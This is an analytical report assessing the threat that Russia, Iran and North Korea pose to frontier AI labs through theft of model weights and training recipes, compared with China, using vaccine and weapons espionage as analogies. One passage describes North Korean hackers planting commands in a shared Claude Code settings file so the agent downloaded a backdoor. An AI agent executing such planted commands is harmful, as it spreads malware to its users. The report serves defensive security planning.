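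Kimsuky, the North Korean spying group, has started running free AI models on its own machines. Genians, a South Korean security company, found three programs for running AI models in the logs of a server that the group used in its attacks. The group had set up one of them to answer questions from a collection of documents, which could include stolen ones. It had also collected speech recognition software that could transcribe recorded calls. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) dates the finding to 10 August.

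Running models this way keeps the group's work private and avoids the rising price of stolen accounts. Google found that average black-market prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US.

A group that can run a free model privately has learned part of what it would need to run a stolen one. But Kimsuky's hackers had also saved introductory guides from Korean blogs, and Genians found no sign that they had trained a model and judged that they were still learning. If they are typical, North Korean intelligence isn't yet ready to get much out of a frontier model's weights, although another unit may be further ahead.

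The attacks on cryptocurrency companies that Google reported in November used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spread malware to its users. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the North Korean hackers posed as recruiters and sent people to fake meeting pages, where they persuaded them to run a supposed diagnostic script. Once inside a company's shared code, the hackers changed a Claude Code settings file. Any colleague who then started the agent in that folder downloaded a backdoor. Google saw this in several break-ins in North America and Europe, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026).

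The hackers used Claude Code's settings file, which is meant to be shared and can tell the agent to run commands when it starts. They did not break into Anthropic or exploit a flaw in Claude Code. The targets so far have been companies that hold cryptocurrency, but engineers at AI labs also use coding agents and share code, so the same method could spread malware inside a lab once hackers had deceived one employee.

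Google's November findings also included software that had found and exploited flaws in websites with no human involved. Its settings contained comments in Russian. Cornelißen notes that Google did not attribute it to any group, and a Russian-speaking criminal could have written it as easily as an intelligence officer.

The table lists the main cases, except Iran's drone strikes on data centres, which were acts of war against buildings. No deliberate attack by these three states on a frontier lab's weights or recipes is publicly known, so the table includes none.

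| Date | State | Target | What the attackers reached or used | Who made the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Espionage for other purposes** | | | | |
| November 2023 to early 2024 | Russia | Microsoft | Senior staff's email, then some source code | Microsoft |
| **By accident** | | | | |
| 31 March 2026 | North Korea | Users of Axios, including OpenAI | A process for signing Mac apps | Larsen and colleagues |
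| **Entry for pay** | | | | |
| January to April 2024 | North Korea | Maker of AI-powered defence equipment | Technical files | US Department of Justice |
| **Use of AI products** | | | | |
| Late 2025 | Iran | People APT42 wanted to deceive | Gemini | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Reported May 2026 | North Korea | Known software flaws | An AI model, for testing attacks | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
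| Reported August 2026 | North Korea | Kimsuky's usual spying targets | Free models on its own server | Genians |
| Reported September 2026 | Russia | Ukrainian and European governments, drone makers | Claude | Anthropic |
| Reported October 2026 | Russia and Iran | Foreign readers and news outlets | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Reported November 2026 | North Korea | Cryptocurrency companies | Shared code and Claude Code settings | Google, in Cornelißen |

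### What silence proves

The lack of known attacks on model weights could mean that the three states have not tried, or that nobody has found out. Which explanation is more likely depends on how often attempts become public. If each attempt has a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability that all stay hidden is 0.59 for five attempts (0.9^5) and 0.12 for twenty (0.9^20). The lack of known attacks is therefore quite compatible with a few attempts but makes a long campaign unlikely.

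An attempt becomes public only if somebody detects it, ties it to a state and publishes the finding. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 40% and 50%, together they would give the 10%. Detection and attribution are much less likely when the attacker is skilled. If the chance of each fell to 20%, only 2% of attempts would become public, and there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of twenty attempts did.

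The last column of the next table gives the chance that a state has run a campaign of twenty attempts, given that none has been recorded. The calculation starts from an assumed 30% chance that the state has run such a campaign and a 70% chance that it has made no attempts.

| Chance that one attempt becomes public | Five attempts all stay hidden | Twenty attempts all stay hidden | Chance of a twenty-attempt campaign, given silence |
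|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (careless attacker) | 0.17 | 0.0008 | Below 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.12 | 5% |
| 2% (skilled attacker) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 22% |

With a careless attacker, silence all but rules out the campaign. With a skilled one, it lowers the estimate only from 30% to 22%.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but a state that hides one operation well will probably hide the next one too. If we can't tell whether a state's chance of exposure is 2% or 18% per attempt, and think both equally likely, the average is still 10%, but the probability that all twenty attempts stay hidden rises to about 0.34, nearly three times the earlier figure. The absence of recorded attempts is therefore weaker evidence when we are unsure how skilled the attacker is.

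Labs also have more reason to disclose some incidents than others. OpenAI had to explain the Axios case because its customers needed to update their apps. It did not tell the public about the 2023 forum breach, partly because the hacker had taken no customer information, and the story came out more than a year later. Customers would not need to do anything after a theft of model weights either. An attempt made in the autumn of 2026 has also had little time to come to light.

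The lack of public reports is most informative about Iran, because its hackers often boast about their attacks and would probably want credit for a successful one on an American AI company. North Korea is harder to judge. Its biggest crimes are well known partly because stolen cryptocurrency can be traced on public ledgers, and a copied model can't be traced that way.

The public record is least informative about Russia, whose hackers tampered with SolarWinds for more than a year before anyone exposed them. If each operation has a 10% chance of becoming public, it takes seven operations before at least one is more likely than not to have done so. At 2% it takes 35, and Russia may not have aimed that many operations at AI labs even if it wants their models.

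## What the hacking of vaccine and weapons research suggests

Public reports of attacks on AI labs are too few to settle what Russia, Iran and North Korea intend. Another way to judge is by analogy with other research they wanted, above all COVID-19 vaccines and weapons. The argument has four steps:

1. When a field of research becomes strategically urgent, these states hack the organisations that lead it.
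2. Frontier AI is now as urgent to them as vaccines were in 2020.
3. Stealing from an AI lab would help them about as much as stealing from a vaccine maker or an arms company.
4. So they will hack AI labs.

Even in an urgent field, a state has little reason to steal research it can't use.

### Vaccine research in 2020 and 2021

Russian intelligence went after vaccine developers within months of the COVID-19 outbreak. On 16 July 2020, Britain, Canada and the United States accused the Russian group APT29 of targeting developers in all three countries. According to NCSC's *Advisory* (2020), the group had done so "throughout 2020" and was "highly likely" (an 80% to 90% chance on the British scale) trying to steal information about developing and testing vaccines. The agencies named no victims and no stolen data. Officials said the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine, not sabotage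 anyone else's, and suggested they had had little success, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*.

Russia registered its own vaccine, Sputnik V, less than four weeks after the advisory. In October 2021 a British tabloid claimed that a Russian agent had stolen AstraZeneca's "blueprint" in person and that Russia had copied it. *Russia furiously denies stealing AstraZeneca ‘blueprint’ to make Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine* (Meyer, 2021) reports the Russian denials and compares the two vaccines. Both use modified adenoviruses, a type of cold virus, to deliver genetic instructions. AstraZeneca's vaccine uses a chimpanzee adenovirus, while Sputnik V uses two human ones. Sputnik V's developer, the Gamaleya Center, had already used those two against Ebola.

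A second newspaper, the Daily Express, withdrew its version of the copying claim. But The Insider's *Russian media claim British newspaper has denied Russian spies swiped AstraZeneca's blueprints* points out that the correction did not deny the theft. Stolen data could still have helped Gamaleya adapt its method to the new virus, according to the article, but nobody has publicly shown that it did.

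Russian military intelligence also targeted vaccine developers, through a group known as Fancy Bear. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (November 2020) describes attacks by Fancy Bear and two North Korean groups, one of them Lazarus, on seven companies in five countries. Most of the companies were testing vaccines on people. Fancy Bear tried huge numbers of passwords, while the North Koreans posed as recruiters or WHO officials. Microsoft said its products had blocked most of the attacks and that it had offered help where they succeeded, which implies that some did. It did not say what the hackers took.

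Kaspersky's *Never enough* (2020) attributes two more break-ins to Lazarus with high confidence. The group breached a drug company on 25 September 2020 and a health ministry body on 27 October, according to Business Standard's *Kaspersky reveals two APT incidents related to vaccine research*. Lazarus infected the ministry's servers the same way it had infected cryptocurrency businesses, so North Korea could use its methods for stealing money against research targets with little change.

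The best-known North Korean case is also the most disputed. In February 2021 Ha Tae-keung, a South Korean lawmaker, told reporters that the country's National Intelligence Service (NIS) had told parliament about a North Korean hack of Pfizer. Associated Press' *S. Korea spy agency* (2021) reports that the NIS called Ha's account "wrong" and said it had not named any company. Ha stood by his account, saying he had read about the hack in documents that lawmakers had to return after the briefing. The NIS did confirm that North Korea had tried to steal vaccine information.

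Suspected North Korean hackers tried to break into at least nine health companies in 2020, including AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. In *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine know-how, lawmaker says*, Cha and Shin (2021) cite health experts who thought the hackers might want to sell the data rather than make a vaccine. By then North Korea expected about two million donated doses, according to DW's *South Korea* (2021). At two doses each, that would cover one million of its 25 million people. North Korea is not known to have produced its own vaccine.

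The main public evidence against Iran is a fake login page that hackers sent to a senior executive at Gilead Sciences, the American maker of the antiviral drug remdesivir. They sent it in April 2020, about two months after Iran confirmed its first COVID-19 cases. Fox Business' *Iran-linked hackers targeted Gilead Sciences* reports that the attempt used servers previously linked to Charming Kitten. Reuters investigated but could not establish whether the attempt worked, who had ordered it or why, and Iran denied involvement. Iran had a plausible motive, since it had the most recorded COVID-19 deaths in the Middle East. But the executive handled legal and corporate affairs, so the mailbox probably held more about contracts than about drug research.

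The clearest use of stolen vaccine documents followed a break-in at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews medicines for the European Union. Reuters (2021) reported that a Dutch newspaper's anonymous sources blamed Chinese spies and a Russian intelligence agency. According to Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator*, the Russians reportedly had access for more than a month and were mostly interested in who was buying the Pfizer vaccine and how much they were buying.

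Somebody then published some of the documents online. The EMA said the perpetrators had first altered some emails in a way that could "undermine trust in vaccines", according to RAPS (2021). This was influence work and did not help anyone make a vaccine. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in The BMJ, dates two of the leaked emails to late November 2020, more than three months after Russia registered Sputnik V. If Russia was responsible, it spied on other vaccine developers even after it had its own vaccine.

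### Weapons research

North Korea's hackers steal defence research all the time, but Kim Jong Un's priorities seem to affect which companies they attack. The Asia Business Daily's *Daily Average of 1.62 Million Cyber Threats in Public Sector* reports three examples from 2023 that the NIS described in January 2024. After Kim demanded a solution to food shortages, hackers attacked South Korean farming and fisheries institutions. When he stressed naval power in August and September, they attacked shipbuilders. After he ordered more drone production in October, they stole blueprints from drone companies within about three months.

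This pattern may be partly coincidence, because Kim gives a lot of orders. If his hackers attacked a quarter of South Korean industries at any given time, whatever he said, and he gave twelve such orders in a year, about three would match by chance. But The Korea Times' *N. Korea intensifying cyber attacks against S. Korean shipbuilders* (2023) reports that the NIS had already linked the shipbuilding attacks to Kim's instructions in early October 2023, so it did not choose all its examples long afterwards. NK News reported that a later South Korean advisory linked attacks on construction and machinery companies to Kim's local development programme.

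The interest in drones has continued. In October 2025 the security company ESET reported that Lazarus had since March used fake job offers to attack three European defence companies. Some of them worked on drones, and one helped make drone models that Ukraine was using at the front.

The most detailed official account of what North Korea wants is CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign*, a joint advisory by American, South Korean and British agencies from July 2024. Andariel, a group in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, looks for information about tanks, submarines, fighter aircraft, missiles, radar, satellites and uranium enrichment, as well as manufacturing methods such as 3D printing. It takes design drawings, parts lists and contract specifications. The agencies judge that one of its main jobs is to meet "collection requirements" for the nuclear and defence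 programmes, which suggests that somebody gives it lists of what to get.

The targets in the advisory include autonomous underwater vehicles and robot arms, but not AI models. That could change quickly, because Andariel's malware searches a victim's files for military keywords in English and Korean, and adding AI terms would take minutes. Andariel has also sometimes spied on the same organisations that it attacked with ransomware, so an AI company that receives a ransom demand can't assume that the attackers wanted only money.

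North Korea also steals from its partners. From late 2021 until May 2022, its hackers were inside the network of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian company that makes missiles and military spacecraft. Hegel and Milenkoski, in *Comrades in Arms?*, attribute the break-in to North Korea with high confidence. One group had taken over the company's email server, and a backdoor used by a second group, Lazarus, was running elsewhere on the network. The groups may have shared their access, or North Korea may have thought the company important enough to assign to two teams. On the day the company noticed the email break-in, the hackers stopped using the servers that controlled it.

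Nobody outside North Korea knows what the hackers took, if anything. Markus Schiller, a missile expert quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said that "getting plans won't help you much in building these things", though he thought there was a lot to learn from the company. Jeffrey Lewis, another expert, would have most wanted the company's method of fuelling a missile at the factory and sealing it shut, which is difficult because the propellant is corrosive. In late 2021, around when the break-in began, North Korea announced that it was doing the same.

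The case became public only because one of the company's IT staff accidentally uploaded internal emails to a site that security researchers use. The NIS has also counted several attempts to hack Russian defence companies, according to The Asia Business Daily. Good relations with Pyongyang would therefore not protect a Chinese AI lab that had something North Korea wanted.

The North Korean thefts most closely related to AI involved chips. Hackers breached at least two South Korean semiconductor companies starting in the second half of 2023, according to IT Brew's *North Korea targets South Korean chip makers with cyberattacks* (2024). Shin (2024) reported that the NIS thought one reason for the thefts might be demand from North Korea's satellite and missile programmes. Advanced chips also run AI models, but these thefts are better evidence of North Korea's interest in weapons than of any interest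 in AI.

Russia and Iran steal defence research too. In February 2022 American agencies said Russian state hackers had been breaking into US defence contractors since at least January 2020 and had taken sensitive but unclassified information about weapons. In 2026 Anthropic reported a similar theft, of drone vision software. In September 2025 the security company Check Point described Iranian hackers using fake recruitment sites to attack defence and aviation companies in Europe.

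Iran has also stolen research on a large scale without a sudden emergency to prompt it. In 2018 American prosecutors accused nine Iranians of taking more than 31 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property from about 320 universities, partly for the Revolutionary Guards. Such cases suggest that these states collect useful research even when they have no urgent need for it, though urgency changes what they look for first and how hard they try. An AI lab could therefore become a target even if it mattered less to them than a vaccine maker did in 2020.

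### How urgent frontier AI is

The pandemic became an emergency for every government within weeks, whereas frontier AI has become important over several years. None of the three states faces a deadline for matching the American labs.

The time before the first public accusation also differs. The advisory on APT29 came 127 days after the WHO declared a pandemic, whereas more than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no government has publicly accused Russia, Iran or North Korea of trying to steal a frontier model.

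Part of this difference has other explanations. Hundreds of hospitals, universities and small biotechnology companies needed to hear about the vaccine hackers, so a public warning made sense. Officials can warn a handful of AI labs in private. The vaccine hackers also sent phishing emails and guessed passwords at many companies, which security companies are much more likely to notice than one careful operation against a single lab. Even so, the comparison suggests that these states have not yet gone after frontier models as widely as they went after vaccines.

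The three countries' urgent needs seem to be narrower than frontier AI. Russia needs drones that can find their targets when Ukraine jams their signals, and stolen vision software helps with that directly. Iran's most pressing needs since the war of June 2025 are probably air defences and missiles. Kim Jong Un has attended tests of AI-equipped attack drones, but he has not publicly ordered North Korea to match the large models of American labs. If the NIS is right about how his hackers choose targets, such an order would be a useful warning that attacks on AI companies might follow within about three months.

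### What a thief could do with the data

Vaccine research, weapons designs, training recipes and model weights differ in ways that affect whether they are worth stealing. The entries in this table are rough, and individual cases vary.

| | Vaccine research | Weapons designs | Training recipes | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Megabytes for key documents | Megabytes to gigabytes | A few sentences, or a large body of code | A terabyte or more |
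| What the thief still needs | Drug factories and clinical trials | Materials, factories and test sites | Chips, data and engineers | A few AI servers |
| Substitute | Other countries' vaccines | Older designs or purchases from partners | Published research | Open-weight models |
| Useful life | Months to a few years | Often decades | Weeks to years | Months for most uses |

Vaccine files are faster to steal than a frontier AI model because they are much smaller. The leaked EMA files came to just over 40 megabytes, according to the BMJ article, although the hackers may have taken more than was leaked. At one megabit per second, copying 40 megabytes takes just over five minutes, while copying a one-terabyte model takes about three months. The Iranian university thefts show that a state can collect dozens of terabytes, but they took several years and averaged about 100 gigabytes per university,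 a tenth of the size of such a model.

Russia also had an industry that could use vaccine data. Gamaleya had a working method that it had already used against earlier diseases, so even a little stolen information about doses or side effects might have saved it time. Russia's AI developers have engineers but too few chips to make similar use of the best training recipes.

A country with a good free model has less reason to steal one, but the vaccine cases suggest that it would still have other reasons to spy. The hackers who reportedly cared most about who was buying Pfizer's vaccine could have used that information to sell Sputnik V or discredit a competitor. A Russian intelligence officer with a good free model might still want to know what an American lab will release next, or which armed forces are its customers. That information would be in emails and planning documents, not in the model's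 weights.

A stolen model, however, is a finished product. Once its weights are running on suitable machines, it gives answers of the same quality as the original. Someone who steals vaccine documents still has to turn them into a reliable product, and even Pfizer, with all of its own documents, had trouble doing that. The BMJ article describes how the share of intact mRNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, fell from about 78% in the clinical trial batches to about 55% in the first commercial batches. Regulators did not know why at first, and Pfizer had to change its manufacturing. A thief would have faced the same problem with less experience.

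This makes a model more rewarding to steal than almost any vaccine document, at least for a state with the servers to run it. But the advantage doesn't last. The SS-19, the missile Lewis had in mind, dates from the 1970s, and its fuelling method was still valuable half a century later. A model stolen in December 2026 may be no better than a free one by the summer of 2027. North Korea can spend years learning from a missile design, but it would have to start using a stolen model almost immediately.

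Recipes are much more like vaccine research than weights are, because they can be small and the thief still has to develop them. The hacking of vaccine research is therefore a stronger reason to expect attempts to steal recipes than attempts to steal weights.

### What survives for each state

There is evidence that Russia's intelligence services go after foreign research when it matters to the state. Two of them targeted vaccine developers in the same year, and they appear to have continued after Russia had a vaccine. They can reasonably be expected to look for an AI lab's plans, its dealings with Western armed forces, and any methods that would help with drones or smaller models. These cases add little evidence that Russia would steal model weights. Its interest in doing so depends mainly on whether a restricted model is much better at hacking than a freely available one.

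North Korea has the strongest record of stealing research for a specific programme, and it has kept doing so for years despite public accusations, even stealing from a partner. But there is no sign that Kim has given frontier AI the same kind of priority. If he does, his hackers will probably attack AI companies soon afterwards, starting with the easiest to break into. Until then, they are more likely to steal AI that is already part of a drone or another weapon.

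The evidence from vaccine hacking is weakest for Iran, because it is mostly one fake login page whose sponsor is unknown. The thefts from universities and defence companies are better evidence. They suggest that Iranian hackers would read an AI researcher's email if they could trick the researcher into giving up a password, but not that Iran would spend months trying to copy a terabyte of weights.

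## How the three states compare with China

Most people who plan the defence of AI labs have China in mind, so it is the natural benchmark for Russia, Iran and North Korea. Chinese companies train models close to the American frontier, so they could use stolen weights or recipes immediately. The record of Chinese attempts to copy American AI is also much longer, although most of it involves companies and individuals rather than the Chinese state.

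### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but they did not include a model's weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

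In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires a link to a foreign state (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

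Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled organisations. Chhabria concluded that Ding had merely come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026), and he is appealing.

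Some later accounts still call Ding a convicted spy, including China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), which reports October's American sanctions on his company and on an investment firm and its funds. After the ruling, the case is instead evidence that China has enough AI investors and start-ups that an engineer may steal recipes without any spy asking him to. Russia has far fewer, and Iran and North Korea have hardly any. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet they went on for about 11 months.

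### Phishing at OpenAI

In May 2024 OpenAI learned that a group called SweetSpecter was sending malicious emails to some of its employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how the hackers posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of error messages while malware that could take screenshots and copy files installed itself in the background. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails.

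This is the closest public case to a foreign intelligence service trying to break into a frontier lab. But OpenAI called the group only a "suspected China-based adversary", and did not say what the group wanted. SweetSpecter's earlier targets were mostly political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, so it may have been looking for particular users' conversations rather than training methods. Public evidence that the Chinese state itself has tried to steal a model's weights is therefore nearly as weak as the evidence against Russia.

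### Copying by distillation

The evidence that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation is much stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them supplied by resellers who replaced each account as soon as Anthropic closed it. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training material for reasoning models. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

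The volume then grew. Anthropic's September figures, collected in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), show more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba from May to July 2026, and more than 23 million linked to Moonshot. DeepSeek made 12.1 million in 14 days in July. That is about 860,000 a day, nearly six times the total Anthropic had reported for DeepSeek's entire earlier campaign. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

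American agencies went further in their advisory of 8 September. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and accused Moonshot of copying from 18 American models. But according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government directed them.

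China rejects the US claims of "malicious" distillation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed Chinese AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". CyberScoop reports that distillation is common in the industry and that American labs face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work.

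It is not known how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic writes that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part", but EconoTimes notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' measure its contribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it supports limits on chip exports to China, which look less effective if Chinese companies are catching up through good engineering. China does have a large pool of AI talent. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

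The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped Alibaba either. If we assume 2,000 tokens per exchange, its 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the roughly 36 trillion it used to train its Qwen3 models of 2025. But developers use distilled answers mainly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a big difference.

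In October Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This allows a better test of whether distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. If it is, the models that Chinese companies train from now on should fall further behind. The test will be imperfect because distillers can turn to other labs' models or buy records of conversations from third parties.

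### The four states on five points

The ratings below are inferred from public evidence. They concern the theft of weights or recipes unless the entry mentions something else.

| | China | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for the asset | High | Moderate | Low to moderate | Low, but higher for disruption in war |
| Ability to use it | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Capacity to take it | Very high | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
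| Record of trying | Suspected phishing of OpenAI; distillation by companies | No known attempt | No known deliberate attempt | No known theft; drones and threats against data centres |
| Restraint through fear of consequences | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate in peace, weak in war |

China needs American training recipes because its companies compete with American labs and can't freely buy the best chips. It needs model weights somewhat less, since its own models are only months behind. Russia has narrower needs. Its spies could use a restricted hacking model, and its armed forces want AI for drones. North Korea's heists already succeed without a frontier model, and it would struggle to sell a stolen one. Iran's hackers mostly deceive people, and free models are good enough for that. In a war, though, Iran gains from damaging a data centre even if it has no use for AI.

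The three states trail China most in their ability to use a stolen model. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could run about 41,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, while the Indian shipments to Russia could run about 555. Russia gets a moderate rating because it has enough chips for its spies but not for training very large models. North Korea and Iran could probably run only a few copies.

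China also has the greatest capacity to break in. CISA (2025) and its partners warned in August 2025 that Chinese state hackers were keeping long-term access to critical networks on several continents. Copying a large model unnoticed takes that kind of access. China has a further advantage in hardware because American data centres contain Chinese parts. Russia comes next because of its skill at staying hidden, although the war occupies many of its best people. North Korea can place workers inside companies and tamper with the software those companies use, but it has too few specialists for the most demanding operations. Iran is patient and has some people who are good at deception, but it has a poor record against well-defended targets.

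China has more known attempts to steal or copy frontier models than the other three states, partly because the count includes Chinese companies. Mahmood, in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese firms of distillation. Nobody has made a similar accusation against a Russian, Iranian or North Korean developer, and Iran and North Korea have no developer able to distil on that scale. If we count only what intelligence services have done, China's lead is one blocked phishing campaign by a suspected Chinese group. None of the known cases involving the other three states, including Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's buildings, was an attempt to steal a frontier model.

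The hardest point to judge is how restrained China is compared with the other three. American intelligence wrote in 2025 that China was more cautious than they were about looking aggressive, and it has a lot of trade to lose. Its AI companies also have customers to lose, since ABC News reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is gaining users in the United States. Yet public accusation didn't stop Moonshot, whose reported exchanges rose from 3.4 million in February's disclosure to 23 million in three months of the summer. China can also retaliate, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that it threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain its AI models.

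Russia has already lost most of its business with the West, but it still avoids steps that it fears might bring the United States directly into the war in Ukraine. North Korea has very little left that the United States could take away. Iran held back in June 2025 but not in March 2026, so it has two entries.

### The case for planning against China

Analysts tend to write more about China than about Russia, Iran or North Korea, and *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) is typical. Arnold, a political scientist, thinks Chinese intelligence is "very likely" targeting American labs and warns that China could use stolen AI to gain military and economic superiority. Arnold gives Russia one sentence, describing its intelligence service as capable and warning that it could also steal secrets and cause havoc, and does not mention Iran or North Korea.

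There are good reasons to focus on China. It is the only one of the four countries that rates high on all three of need, use and capacity. A theft by China could also change which country leads in AI, whereas a theft by Russia would mainly give its spies a better tool for some months. Planning for the strongest attacker is also simple, because a lab that can stop a patient Chinese team from copying its weights over the network can stop a less skilled Iranian team that tries the same thing.

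That last argument works only when the weaker attacker uses the same route. Planning for China's habits is much riskier than planning for its level of skill. If a lab's security staff looked for employees with undisclosed Chinese employers, applications to Chinese talent programmes or frequent trips to Beijing, they might have caught Ding, but they would miss a North Korean working remotely through a laptop in Arizona under a real American's name. A rule that nobody can copy weights by themselves would hinder both, because it applies regardless of who the thief works for.

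Protection against theft doesn't stop missiles, and it can make a strike more damaging. A lab that keeps its best model at one isolated site, with as few copies as possible, gives thieves fewer targets but loses more if a drone hits the building. A second isolated site can reduce this problem, at considerable expense. Attackers can also sabotage a data centre without explosives. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes attacks able to paralyse one for less than $20,000.

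Some defences are useful almost only against China. For example, Anthropic's new safeguards against distillation protect it from companies that train large models, but do little to stop a Russian intelligence service from stealing the weights or a North Korean from getting hired to earn a salary.

Deterrence also works better against some states than others. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 officials, industry leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The threat of sanctions or lost trade could influence China, but it would have little effect on North Korea, or on Iran while American aircraft were bombing it. Against North Korea and Iran, labs have to rely more on making attacks fail.

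### Three weaker attackers together

Even if each of the three states is unlikely to succeed, one of them may. Suppose that each has a 5% chance a year of a successful operation against a given lab, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 14% in a year (1 − 0.95^3) and about 54% over five years (1 − 0.95^15). The 5% is illustrative. Nobody has measured the real figures, which surely differ between the three states, and "success" would mean different things for a Russian spy and an Iranian drone.

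The total is probably too high because it assumes independence, and all three states may depend on the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lab uses badly flawed software, and that each state would have a 50% chance of getting in with the flaw and no chance without it. Each state still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 9% (0.1 × (1 − 0.5^3)). If the three always succeed or fail together, it falls to 5%. It cannot exceed 15%, the sum of the three chances, so 14% is close to the maximum for these inputs.

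Independence can also fail because one attack changes the odds of the next. A lab that catches a North Korean employee will check its other staff more carefully, which makes a Russian recruit's work harder. But North Korean hackers might sell Russia access to the lab, or a wave of Iranian attacks might distract the security team while another attacker copies files. In these cases the 5% figure is wrong for the later attacker.

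How much the three states matter compared with China depends on whether defences against China also work against them. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 20% chance of succeeding each year and the other three have 5% each. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is then about 31%. If the lab cuts China's chance to 5% with measures that don't affect the others, the total falls only to about 19%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the three weaker states. If the same measures also cut each of their chances to 1%, the total falls to about 8%. Limits on who can copy weights probably reduce the risk from all four states, while safeguards against distillation probably reduce only the risk from China.
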